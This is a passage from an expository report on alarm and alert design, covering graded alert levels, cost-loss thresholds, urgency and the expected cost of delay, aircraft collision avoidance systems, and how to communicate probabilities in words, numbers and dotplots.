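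Zirk and colleagues doubt that many designers would choose a system that misses more events, since people could blame the designers for the misses. They recommend four levels as a compromise. Their results depend on penalizing misses and false alarms equally, which favors a strict threshold. The comparison changes when a miss is expensive, as in the compressor example. A three-level version of that system could keep the original threshold for warnings and use the strictest setting for alarms. In 10,000 shifts, it would give 98 alarms, 71% of them true, and 492 warnings, 5% of them true.

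The next table compares an operator who acts on every alert with one who behaves more like the students. The second operator acts on every alert that is at least 70% likely to be true, but acts on weaker ones only as often as they are true:

| Compressor alert | Acts on every alert | Matches response to weaker alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, original setting | $16.8 million | $86.6 million |
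| Two levels, strictest setting | $32.0 million | $32.0 million |
| Three levels | $16.8 million | $31.2 million |

The original two-level alert is better than the strict one if operators act on more than about 82% of its alerts. A plant that can achieve this through training or firm procedures should not give up 25 detected faults to make the alerts more believable. The three-level version is the safer choice when the designer does not know how operators will behave. Operators still need to act on its warnings, because even a 5% chance of a fault is above the 2% threshold.

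### Experiments in which extra levels did not help

In the cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, adding a third alert level did not generally help pilots and sometimes made them perform worse. Each experiment had 12 student pilots. In the first, pilots kept the cursor on target less accurately with three levels than with two. In the second, three levels made them worse at telling conflicts from safe passes when the flying task was difficult.

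One likely reason is that the extra level added little information. In the second experiment, 72% of the two-level alerts were true. With three levels, 71% of red alerts and 50% of amber alerts were true, so the red alerts were no more reliable than the two-level alerts. By contrast, the system in the Berlin experiments split alerts that were true 43% of the time into alarms that were true 88% of the time and warnings that were true 29%. The pilots could also check the alerts by looking at the other aircraft on the display.

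The cockpit experiments and the study by Zirk and colleagues agree that people work well with alerts that are true about 70% of the time, although they seem to disagree about the threshold. The Berlin system reached that reliability with a strict threshold and the cockpit system with a lower one. Pilots detected conflicts more accurately and flew better in the second cockpit experiment, which used the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems whose alerts are mostly false. Colcombe's dissertation on the same type of traffic display reports four experiments in which higher false alarm rates worsened performance on the other tasks, and three-level alerts did not eliminate this effect.

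*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested graded alerts on simulated subway baggage checks. Participants searched X-ray images for items such as knives and guns, with help from an automated detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. A two-level version labeled each bag "Danger" or "Safe", and a four-level version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for doubtful cases.

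The two-level and four-level versions did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability. At 90%, participants were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones with two levels. With four levels, they did worse than the detector would have done alone. Zhou suggests that the additional messages caused stress and confusion without adding much information. It is plausible that they added little information, because only 16 of every 100 images got one of the doubtful labels at 90% reliability, compared with 64 at 70%.

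Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable systems and two-level alarms for more reliable ones. The evidence weakly supports the second recommendation but not the first. The data came from 18 graduate students, six at each level of reliability, and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item, far more than in a real subway.

Operators can get poor results with a good detector even without graded labels. In *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer observe that operators often rely on alarm systems too little, so the person and the system together do worse than the system alone. They consider overconfidence and lack of trust as possible causes. In *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems*, Rieger, Koob and colleagues (2022) found that participants needed less evidence to agree with the system than to disagree with it. This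 tendency to agree may be too weak when the system is much better than the person.

### When more levels help

If an operator has only two possible actions, no other evidence and fixed costs, a single threshold at C / L provides all the information the decision requires, so in theory extra levels cannot improve on it. The laboratory tasks without checking were close to this situation, which helps explain why a strict two-level alarm could do so well. Extra levels are more useful when the operator has more than two possible actions, other evidence or varying costs.

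Operators may have evidence of their own. Suppose the compressor sounds normal, and a healthy bearing is three times as likely to sound normal as a faulty one. This lowers the chance of a fault after an alert from a two-level system from 16% to 6%, which is still above the threshold, so the operator should still shut down. With three levels, the chance of a fault falls from 71% to 45% after an alarm and from 5% to 1.8% after a warning. Because 1.8% is just below the threshold, the operator can keep the compressor running after a warning. The calculation assumes that the monitor and the operator's hearing do not tend to fail on the same shifts.

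Costs may also change from day to day. If a shutdown during peak demand cost $100,000, the threshold would rise to 10%. The operator should then act on alarms and keep running after warnings. A two-level alert with a 16% predictive value would lead to a shutdown every time.

The same applies when a manufacturer sells one monitor to plants with different base rates. In a plant where faults develop in only 0.1% of shifts, the original alert would be true just under 2% of the time, which is slightly too low to justify a shutdown. Splitting the alert would produce alarms that are true about 20% of the time, which is enough to justify a shutdown, and warnings that are true about 0.5% of the time, which is not. A stricter two-level setting would work equally well there, but the manufacturer would have to adjust it for each plant.

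A warning is also useful if it has its own response. Suppose that an inspection costs $8,000 and always shows whether the bearing is faulty. After a warning, inspecting first is much cheaper than shutting down immediately, because 95% of the bearings are healthy. After an alarm, an immediate shutdown is cheaper, because most inspections would only confirm the fault. Over 10,000 shifts, shutting down after all 590 alerts costs $11.8 million. Inspecting after every alert, and shutting down only for real faults, costs $6.6 million. Inspecting after warnings and shutting down immediately after alarms costs $6.4 million. Most of the saving comes from inspecting before shutting down, but using two alert levels also avoids 98 inspections.

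Each extra level should therefore have its own response and a predictive value clearly different from those of adjacent levels. If even a warning is likely enough to be true to justify a shutdown, as the compressor's 5% warning is on an ordinary day, the warning procedure should call for a shutdown.

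## Working out how urgent a risk is

An operator can use the cost-loss threshold to decide whether to act on an alert, but not how soon. The threshold treats the loss as fixed, but many losses grow while the operator waits. For example, a leak spreads, and a damaged bearing wears away the shaft it supports.

### The expected cost of delay

The expected cost of delay puts a figure on urgency:

expected cost of delay = p × [L(t) − L(0)]

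Here p is the probability of the event, L(t) is the loss if the event is real and the operator acts after a delay of t, and L(0) is the loss if the operator acts at once.

Suppose that two alerts reach the compressor's operator together. One gives a 60% chance that the seal on a pump has worn out, in which case the leak costs $500 for every hour until someone replaces it. The other is the compressor's warning, which means a 5% chance of a bearing fault. If the fault is real, the damage grows by $60,000 a minute until it reaches the full $1,000,000 after about 17 minutes. A ten-minute delay has very different costs:

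| | Worn seal | Compressor fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 5% |
| Extra loss from 10 minutes' delay, if real | $83 | $600,000 |
| Expected cost of 10 minutes' delay | $50 | $30,000 |

The operator should deal with the compressor first, although its fault is much less likely. Sorting by probability would put the two alerts in the wrong order, and sorting by severity can also misplace alerts. A crack in a storage tank might eventually cause a $5 million spill, but if a repair next week would work as well as one today, a day's delay costs almost nothing.

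Some losses do not grow steadily. If a satellite has to move by 3 p.m. to avoid a piece of debris, waiting an hour at 9 a.m. does very little harm, but waiting an hour at 2:30 p.m. could destroy the satellite. The operator needs to know the deadline more than an hourly rate of loss. Urgency can also fall to zero because it is too late to act. After 17 minutes, for example, a shutdown can no longer save any of the faulty compressor.

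*Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a 1999 paper (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), uses a more general definition. It compares the best action available now with the best action available after the delay, which may be different. At a 5% chance of a fault, shutting down the compressor at once costs $20,000, shutting it down after t minutes costs an expected $20,000 + $3,000t, and never shutting it down costs an expected $50,000. The last two options cost the same at ten minutes, and from then on the operator does better to let the machine run. The two definitions therefore agree for the first ten minutes, but after that the expected cost of delay stays at $30,000, whereas the simpler formula would take it up to $50,000.

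### Checking before acting

The operator may be able to check the bearing before deciding. Suppose that a check takes t minutes, costs nothing in itself and always gives the right answer. If the bearing is healthy, the compressor keeps running and the operator pays nothing. If it is faulty, the operator pays for the shutdown and for the damage done during the check. The expected cost is:

0.05 × ($20,000 + $60,000t) = $1,000 + $3,000t

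Shutting down immediately costs $20,000. Checking first is cheaper only if it takes less than about six minutes.

For any alert, the longest worthwhile check is:

(1 − p) × C / (p × r)

Here C is the cost of the protective action and r is the extra loss per minute if the event is real. A higher probability leaves much less time to check, even when the machine and the possible damage are the same:

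| Compressor alert | Chance of a fault | Longest worthwhile check |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, three-level system | 5% | 6 minutes 20 seconds |
| Alert, two-level system | 16% | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| Alarm, three-level system | 71% | 8 seconds |

After an alarm, the operator should simply shut down, because nobody can inspect a bearing in eight seconds.

Real checks cost money or miss some faults, and either shortens the time limit after a warning. If an inspection costs $8,000, the limit drops from over six minutes to 3 minutes 40 seconds. If the check is free but misses one fault in ten, the limit is about five minutes, because a missed fault still costs the full $1,000,000.

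An operator cannot be expected to do this arithmetic while a machine may be breaking. The designer can work out beforehand how long the operator has to verify the alert, and the message should include that time limit, for example: "5% chance of a bearing fault. Check first only if you can finish within 6 minutes. Otherwise, shut down."

The six minutes is the length of the check, not a countdown from the alert. If the operator notices the warning four minutes late, any damage from those four minutes has already happened, so a six-minute check is still worth starting. The satellite's operator, however, has a deadline, and every minute of inattention leaves less time before it. A message about the satellite should therefore give the deadline as a clock time.

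Stating a limit may matter because people tend to check. In the Berlin experiments, participants who could inspect a container after an alarm usually did so, even when it took about 14 seconds. A faulty container did no further damage during the inspection, so the experiments do not show whether people would skip a check that was too slow. An operator who did the same with the compressor's alarms could lose a lot of money.

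### Ranking Space Shuttle faults

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013, first presented in 1995) describes Vista, a system that helped flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston monitor the Space Shuttle's propulsion. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, the engineers could let it continue, stop it, or send fuel to other engines. Continuing might destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, but stopping before the Shuttle reached the right speed might force it to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to return to Earth.

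Vista estimated the probability of each fault with a Bayesian network, a model of how faults cause particular sensor readings. The network included faults in the sensors themselves. For example, a reading that rose when physics allowed it only to fall was evidence of a bad sensor. For each action, Vista then calculated:

expected utility of action A at time t = Σ p(H | E) × u(A, H, t)

H is a possible state of the engine, E is the sensor evidence, and u(A, H, t) is the value of taking action A after a delay of t if the engine is in that state. The sum covers all possible states. Experts supplied the values by judging how the chance of ending the mission early, or of losing the Shuttle, changed as a fault persisted.

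The version that entered service in 1993 listed possible faults by probability and recommended actions by expected utility. The early Vista systems could also rank faults by the expected loss from delay in reviewing them. That ranking would put the compressor above the worn seal, reversing their order in the list by probability.

Horvitz and Barry also wanted to decide which readings to put on the screen, since every extra reading takes time to absorb. Their measure, the expected value of revealed information, compares the action an expert would choose from the readings already on display with the action the expert would choose after seeing one more. The computer works out the expected result of each action using probabilities based on all the evidence it has. A reading that would not change the action has a value of zero. A net version also subtracts a penalty for the time spent reading.

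Suppose the compressor's main screen leads the operator to estimate a 1% chance of a fault and keep the machine running, but a hidden temperature graph would raise the estimate to 5%. At 5%, keeping the machine running has an expected cost of $50,000 and shutting it down costs $20,000, so the graph is worth $30,000. Each minute of delay costs $3,000. If the graph takes two minutes to read, its net value is $24,000, and if it takes ten minutes, it is worth nothing. If the main screen had already led the operator to estimate 5%, a graph that raised the estimate to 8% would be worth nothing, because the operator would shut the machine down anyway.

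This measure assumes that the operator reasons just as the model does. For less experienced engineers, Horvitz and Barry proposed predicting what a person would do after seeing each set of readings. Expert trainers built models of trainees' beliefs by taking the full network and removing the distinctions that a trainee would miss. But this took much more work, and Horvitz and Barry considered it better suited to training than to live missions.

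A more serious problem arises if the model is wrong, because a reading that would not change its recommendation might still help an engineer see that the recommendation is mistaken. Vista reduced this danger by letting engineers open any reading by hand. A prototype of the next version highlighted the most valuable readings in color instead of hiding the rest.

Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista. They do not report a controlled test of whether engineers made faster or better decisions with it than with the old screens. Enthusiasm is weak evidence that Vista improved decisions, since the nuclear operators in Norway also liked alarm filtering that hardly changed their performance.

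### When an alert is worth the interruption

An alert has a cost even when it is correct, because it takes the operator away from something else. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel studied this problem with office email at Microsoft. Their rule compares what happens with an alert and without one:

net value of an alert = expected cost of delay without the alert − expected cost of delay with it − expected cost of the interruption

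The system should give the alert when the result is positive. The delay without an alert depends on when the operator would next have looked. An operator who reviews the maintenance screen every ten minutes gains little from an alert about a worn seal, while one who reviews it once a day could gain a lot.

Suppose the compressor's operator is starting up another machine, and an interruption would cost an expected $200 in mistakes and lost time. Each minute of delay costs an expected $5 for the seal and $3,000 for the compressor fault. An immediate alert about the seal is therefore worthwhile only if the operator would otherwise take more than 40 minutes to look, while an alert about the compressor fault is worthwhile if it saves more than four seconds.

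How much an interruption disrupts someone depends on what they are doing. Horvitz and colleagues proposed estimating the disruption from the person's calendar, keyboard and mouse activity, and the sound in the room. A control-room system could use more direct evidence, such as whether a start-up procedure is under way.

A system can also combine several minor alerts into one interruption. If the operator will look at the screen in 20 minutes, telling them about one worn seal now is worth $100, which does not justify a $200 interruption. A single message about five worn seals is worth $500, which justifies the interruption if its total cost, including the time to read the longer message, is less than $500. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values can exaggerate the benefit when messages concern the same matter. For example, five alarms from one broken pump may be worth little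 more than the first alarm alone.

To test part of their method, the researchers trained a program on about 1,500 emails to estimate how time-critical a message was. One of them then rated 200 messages from three days of email on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the program's estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match. The agreement is close, but the ratings came from one person who helped design the system. The test also covered only the urgency of the messages, and did not measure how much interruptions disrupt people or show that people worked better with the alerts.

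### Aircraft collision avoidance

Pilots on a collision course have a deadline. They lose almost nothing by waiting until it is nearly too late to climb or descend out of the way, and after that they may lose everything. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners around the world carry, therefore measures urgency in seconds. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

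time to closest approach = distance between the aircraft / closing speed

Two aircraft closing at 900 knots are 35 seconds from meeting when they are almost 9 nautical miles apart. At 300 knots, they are 35 seconds from meeting at about 3 nautical miles. An alert based on distance alone would come too late in the first case or too early in the second.

TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare to maneuver, and a resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organization, gives these time thresholds:

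| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000–2,350 feet above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350 feet above ground to 5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

Longer warning times would give more protection but also cause more unnecessary alerts. The gap between the two thresholds, usually 10 to 15 seconds, gives the pilots a chance to look before they have to act, but a sudden maneuver by either aircraft can trigger a resolution advisory with much less notice and no traffic advisory before it.

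Time to closest approach can be misleading when aircraft converge slowly. If one aircraft is a mile behind another and gaining at 20 knots, it will take three minutes to catch up, but a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, 1.1 miles for resolution advisories at high altitude. It still checks the difference in altitude before giving an alert.

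The larger weakness is that TCAS makes little use of probability. It estimates the time remaining by assuming that the aircraft are on a collision course. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that in more than four years of American monitoring, most resolution advisories came during normal, safe operations, and 51% involved aircraft flying 500 feet apart vertically under visual procedures.

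Its successor, ACAS X, combines probability and time. The designers assign a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an alert, with further penalties for strengthening an instruction or reversing its direction. The system then chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty, which may be to issue no alert yet.

An invented example shows why it can be best to delay an alert. Suppose that a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 100. An alert now would certainly prevent the near collision. If the system waits five seconds, there is a 70% chance that the aircraft will separate by themselves. In the other 30% of cases, the system gives the alert then, with a 1% risk that the pilot responds too late. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.3 × (100 + 0.01 × 10,000) = 60 points, which is less than the 100 points for alerting now, so the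 system should wait. If the risk of a late response were 10%, the expected penalty for waiting would be 330 points, and the system should give the alert now.

The simple formula for the expected cost of delay leaves out this benefit of waiting because it assumes the operator learns nothing in the meantime. The operator had to check the compressor to get new information, but in the air new measurements arrive every second.

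ACAS X has to make this comparison over many seconds and millions of possible situations. Its designers use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision:

1. They assign a cost to every situation at that moment, with a very high cost for a collision.
2. They move back one step in time. For each situation and each possible piece of advice, they average the costs of what might happen next, weighted by probability, and add the cost of the advice itself.
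3. They record the lowest of these costs as the cost of that situation, then move back another step and repeat.

The result is a table of penalties that the aircraft carries. During a flight, the system estimates where both aircraft might be, weights the penalties by the probability of each position, and selects the advice with the lowest weighted total. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that, as a consequence, when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to delay the alert until it is clear which will end up higher. An early instruction to climb might be wrong, and the system would then have to reverse it. This surprised many TCAS specialists when Kochenderfer and colleagues first showed it.

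The calculation can also favor not alerting when too little time is left for an alert to help. In a simplified version by Kochenderfer and colleagues, pilots always take five seconds to respond, so an alert with less than five seconds remaining carries a penalty and no benefit. The real system allows for a range of response times, since some pilots may react faster. Similarly, if one pilot is not following the original advice, TCAS can reverse the instruction given to the other aircraft, but only when at least four seconds remain.

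In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that an early version of ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS, while giving 40% fewer alerts. But it gave over a third more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the designers had left those approaches out of the model they used to calculate expected costs.

ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, has since become an approved alternative to TCAS. European Union (2025) rules allow turbine-powered aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, or with more than 19 passenger seats, to carry either system. According to EUROCONTROL, simulations with recorded American radar tracks show that the two systems' alerts come within three seconds of each other on average. ACAS Xa generally alerts earlier in dangerous encounters and later in others.

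### When losses and times are unknown

Few plants have the figures these calculations need. Nobody can say with confidence that a bearing fault causes $60,000 of damage a minute, and the losses in a hospital or a cockpit include people's lives. This is a good reason to distrust precise answers, but many decisions do not need them. The compressor fault costs 600 times as much per minute of delay as the worn seal, so even if the engineers had overestimated the compressor's rate of damage by a factor of 100, the operator should still go to the compressor first.

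The time allowed for checking is more sensitive to errors. If the damage rate could be anywhere from $20,000 to $200,000 a minute, the longest worthwhile check after a 5% warning is between just under two minutes and 19 minutes. If the two extremes are equally likely, the average rate is $110,000 a minute, which gives a limit of about three and a half minutes. This is much closer to the shorter limit because the high rate accounts for most of the average. A designer who is unsure of the rate should therefore allow less time than the middle of the range.

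The designers of ACAS X chose numerical penalties for outcomes such as a collision, simulated the system's behavior, and adjusted the penalties until the balance between safety and unnecessary alerts was acceptable. They did not need to put a monetary value on a collision. Katz and colleagues report that this tuning took 15 months. They also describe methods for inferring the balance that regulators, manufacturers and pilots want from the preferences they express. A plant could do something similar by showing its engineers how many shutdowns and missed faults different settings would produce. This works only if the simulation is realistic, and people may still disagree about which balance is acceptable.

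Coarse categories need even less information. Horvitz and colleagues sorted messages into classes and gave each class an assumed rate of loss. They found that two classes, time-critical and everything else, were enough for their program to perform well. The program could average the rates, weighted by the probability that a message belonged to each class, so it did not have to assign the message to just one. An engineer who cannot draw a loss curve for a bearing can probably still say whether waiting matters within seconds, minutes, hours or days.

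*ALARMS* (Carlin, Schurr and Marecki, 2012) describes a cockpit alerting project for NASA that used time bands and covered 60 aircraft subsystems and 20 hazards. A "directive" needed a response in under 10 seconds, a "warning" in 10 to 15 seconds and a "caution" in under 40 seconds, while an "advisory" was not time-critical. A planner then assigned each hazard to the pilot or the automation, on the assumption that the pilot's response was more valuable but slower. In one demonstration with a 20-second deadline, the planner assigned a weather hazard to the pilot while more than five seconds remained, and to the automation after that.

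The demonstration also shows that designers who use coarse time bands still have to assign values to outcomes. When the pilot had too little time to handle both a weather hazard and an altitude hazard, the planner gave the less valuable task to the automation. The designers set these values by hand with sliders, and moving one slider reversed which task the automation received. The planner took 40.5 seconds to solve a problem with only two hazards, so Carlin and colleagues intended to calculate the plans before a flight. They tested the planner on simulated alerts, without pilots.

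The four labels for their time bands also stand for the severity of a hazard, so the scheme is not well suited to a minor problem that needs attention within ten seconds, or a grave one that can wait until landing. The bands also leave out probability. Designers can avoid both problems by estimating the probability, the size of the loss and the time available separately, even if only roughly, and combining them only when they set the alert's priority. If they cannot estimate the time at all, the message should include "time to failure unknown", because an operator could take a missing deadline to mean that the problem can wait.

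## Expressing likelihood in words, numbers and pictures

If a compressor alert means there is a 16% chance of a faulty bearing, the screen could call a fault "unlikely", print "16%", or show 100 dots with 16 filled in. People understand some of these forms much better than others, and the wording can lead an operator to a decision that the probability doesn't support.

### What people understand by "likely"

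Many organizations prefer words to numbers because their knowledge is vague and a number might look too exact. But people attach very different numbers to the same word, and tend to assume that everyone else reads it as they do. Some would take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance, and others would take it to mean 50%. "Possible" is even less informative, since strictly speaking it rules out only 0%.

Official scales are meant to fix this by defining the words. US intelligence agencies use a standard called ICD 203, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scale:

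| Word | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Below 33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Above 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Above 90% |

NATO has a third scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. The compressor's 16% is "very unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale but only "unlikely" on the IPCC and NATO scales.

Readers often don't use the definition of a probability word even when they have it. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put a number on each probability word. The answers departed from the official ranges, but less so when the range appeared next to the word. Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern in 24 countries. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and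 colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment by Budescu's group, in which readers hardly distinguished "likely" (54% on average) from "unlikely" (44%).

The IPCC's ranges may be partly to blame, because they overlap: everything "very likely" is also "likely". Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 ranges, which don't overlap, on 924 volunteers, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the writers had in mind. The results depended on where the official range appeared:

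| Position of the official range | Overlap with the reader's range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that opened when the pointer was on the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who could open the table or the box did so. An operator in the middle of an alert is even less likely to look up a definition. The overlap scores understate how well readers understood the terms, since someone who took "likely (55–80%)" to mean 60–70% would score only 40%. The last column avoids this problem and shows the same advantage for brackets.

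A word may add little to a numerical range. In an experiment using NATO's scale with about 1,200 people, participants understood a range alone as well as a word with a range. Among those given only a word, the median answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had just seen NATO's words listed in order.

### Severity and the wording of small chances

People tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. For example, they gave a higher probability estimate for an "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" rise in sea level if it would drown an island than if high cliffs protected it. Patt and Schrag, in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), observe that people also choose probability words in everyday speech based partly on how big the event is. The IPCC therefore describes probability alone with words that people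 commonly use for probability and consequences together.

People who write warnings can also let severity influence how they describe likelihood. Some weather forecasters in Southeast Asia chose a higher likelihood category for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated probability, even though their warning form had a separate scale for severity. The effect was not consistent between countries. The motive is understandable, because underestimating a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it.

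An operator who overestimates the probability of a fault because a failure would be severe counts the cost of the failure twice. The compressor's 2% shutdown threshold already accounts for the $1,000,000 loss. If the chance of a fault is 1% but the operator treats it as 3% because a failure would be expensive, the operator will spend $20,000 on a shutdown to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. An operator who suspects that the designer has exaggerated may make the opposite error and discount the message. Printing a number leaves less room for interpretation, but severity also affects how people read percentages and pictures.

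Calling a small chance "unlikely" also directs attention to why the event might not happen, while "a small possibility" directs it to why it might. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared such phrases in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one experiment, 481 UK residents took "unlikely" to mean a 24% chance on average and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. Yet 97% of those who read "unlikely" explained the forecast with a reason the event might not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Readers of "unlikely" were also about twice as likely to think the scientist disagreed with colleagues.

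These experiments used climate forecasts and gave mixed results on whether wording affects concern. In one, the wording made no significant difference, while in another, people who read the positive wording of a temperature forecast reported more concern about climate change. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game that is closer to an operator's situation. Players were less likely to evacuate when the game described a landslide as "unlikely" than when it described the landslide as having "a small probability".

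This makes it hard to word alerts about rare and costly events. A 16% chance of a bearing fault justifies a shutdown, but the fault would be "unlikely" or "very unlikely" on all three official scales. "Bearing fault unlikely: shut down" sounds like a contradiction, whereas "small chance of a bearing fault: shut down" does not. A number also works. Juanchich and colleagues found that "10–33%", like "a small probability", drew attention to the possibility that the event would happen.

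### Percentages, counts and ranges

A designer can write the probability that the compressor alert is real as "16%" or as "16 in 100 such alerts are real". The second version makes clear that the figure is a share of alerts. An operator could mistake a bare "16%" for the share of faults that the monitor detects, which is 95%.

Some evidence suggests that counts help. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Cao and colleagues that people who used an AI system to screen for skin cancer adjusted their reliance on it better when it expressed its uncertainty as a frequency. Counts probably help most when people have to combine several figures, as in working out that 95 of 590 alerts are true. They simplify less if the system has already done that calculation.

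Counts can also mislead. Du and colleagues write that if 16 of 100 luggage alarms are true, and missing a threat carries no special penalty, the security officer needs to check only 16 bags, but the officer cannot know which 16. Designers should keep the denominator the same across messages. "1 in 20" is a smaller risk than "1 in 6" but contains the larger number, while "5 in 100" and "16 in 100" are easy to compare.

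People often object that numbers look more exact than they are. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put scores out of ten beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. The analysts resisted at first, partly because readers might think someone had measured or calculated the figures. They got used to it, and the head of the trial reported that people paid more attention to the judgments. Scores out of ten would be too coarse for the compressor, whose 5% warnings and 2% threshold both lie near the bottom of the scale.

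The precision of a displayed figure should depend on the records behind it. If 5 of a plant's 31 alerts were true, the rate is 16%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 33%. With 95 true alerts out of 590, the interval runs from 13% to 19%, which is still too wide to justify printing "16.1%".

A message can give a numerical range, and it should state both ends. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people's estimates were less drawn towards the middle of the scale when they read "0–33%" instead of "<33%".

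A range often makes no difference to an immediate decision. Anything from 7% to 33% is well above the compressor's 2% threshold, so the operator should shut down. Even if a 5% warning had a range of 1% to 10%, which includes the threshold, an operator who had to decide at once should go by the best estimate and shut down. The range is more useful to someone with time to gather evidence, because it shows that a check or better records could change the decision.

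Showing a system's uncertainty may not reduce users' trust in it, though designers may worry that it will. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) cites research on bathroom scales, which found that people treated their weight readings as more precise than they were. Those who understood the uncertainty better trusted the scales more, since they could account for daily changes. Rollwagen and colleagues found that showing ranges made hospital staff less confident in their decisions but did not significantly change their trust in the system. It is unclear whether either result would hold for an alarm that requires action within minutes.

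The designer also has to choose between stating the chance of failure and the chance of success. "84% chance that the bearing is healthy" and "16% chance of a fault" are equally true, but the first makes it sound sensible to keep running the machine. Wintle and colleagues report that people find the same prospect more attractive when it is described by its chance of success. In another study they cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although a control group gave the two phrases the same probability. In the NATO experiment, by contrast, people's estimates did not depend on whether the forecast was about civilians surviving or dying. Framing may therefore change what people decide without changing their estimate of the probability. An alert should give the chance of a fault, because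 the operator has to compare that figure with the threshold.

### Pictures of probability

Du and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested four ways of displaying a predictive value in the friend-or-foe task that Wang and colleagues had used. The value appeared as a pie chart or a random mesh, either integrated with the automated identifier's signal or separate from it. Participants relied on the identifier more appropriately, and were better at telling friend from foe, with the mesh than with the pie chart. They also did better with the integrated displays than with the separate ones, perhaps because they could see the signal and its reliability in a single look.

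Other tests of pictures have been less encouraging. The sonar display by Fletcher and colleagues used rings to show the probability, but it did not help people find targets. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley varied the format of an automated aid's advice in a detection task and found that it did not change how much people depended on the aid. A clearer picture can help an operator read the probability, but the operator still has to combine it with other evidence.

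The display with the best results is the quantile dotplot, which shows when something may happen. Each dot stands for one equally likely outcome. Suppose a forecast of a pump's failure has 20 dots along a time axis, so each dot represents a 5% chance. If three dots lie before the end of the shift, the pump has a 15% chance of failing by then. The operator can find the chance of failure by any other time by counting the dots before it.

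Fernandes and colleagues tested dotplots on 408 people recruited online, who each decided up to 40 times when to leave for a bus. Participants earned coins for time spent on something enjoyable before leaving and for time at their destination, but lost coins for every minute at the bus stop. After each decision they saw when the bus came. By the end, those who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about 5 percentage points more than those who saw only a single predicted time, and their choices were more consistent. People who saw 20 dots did nearly as well, as did those who saw a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each time.

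Text was less reliable. Some participants read a sentence giving the probability that the bus would come at a certain time or later. Sentences that used a 60% or 99% probability worked almost as well as the better pictures, but an 85% version was little better than no uncertainty information. A dotplot lets readers choose the probability they need, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. This could help an operator whose shutdown costs vary from day to day.

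The participants decided quickly, since the whole experiment took 10 minutes on average. But they improved with practice and saw the result of every choice, while an operator may wait months for 40 real alerts. Plants could provide this practice in a simulator. A dotplot also shows only the uncertainty the model has calculated, so the dots would look just as orderly if the model were wrong. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) note that forecasts often involve several types of uncertainty at once.

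Rollwagen and colleagues found that even experienced professionals can misread a common kind of picture. They tested a hospital scheduling system on 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses. The system forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed each forecast as a line, a second added a shaded band for the range of likely values, and a third also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out.

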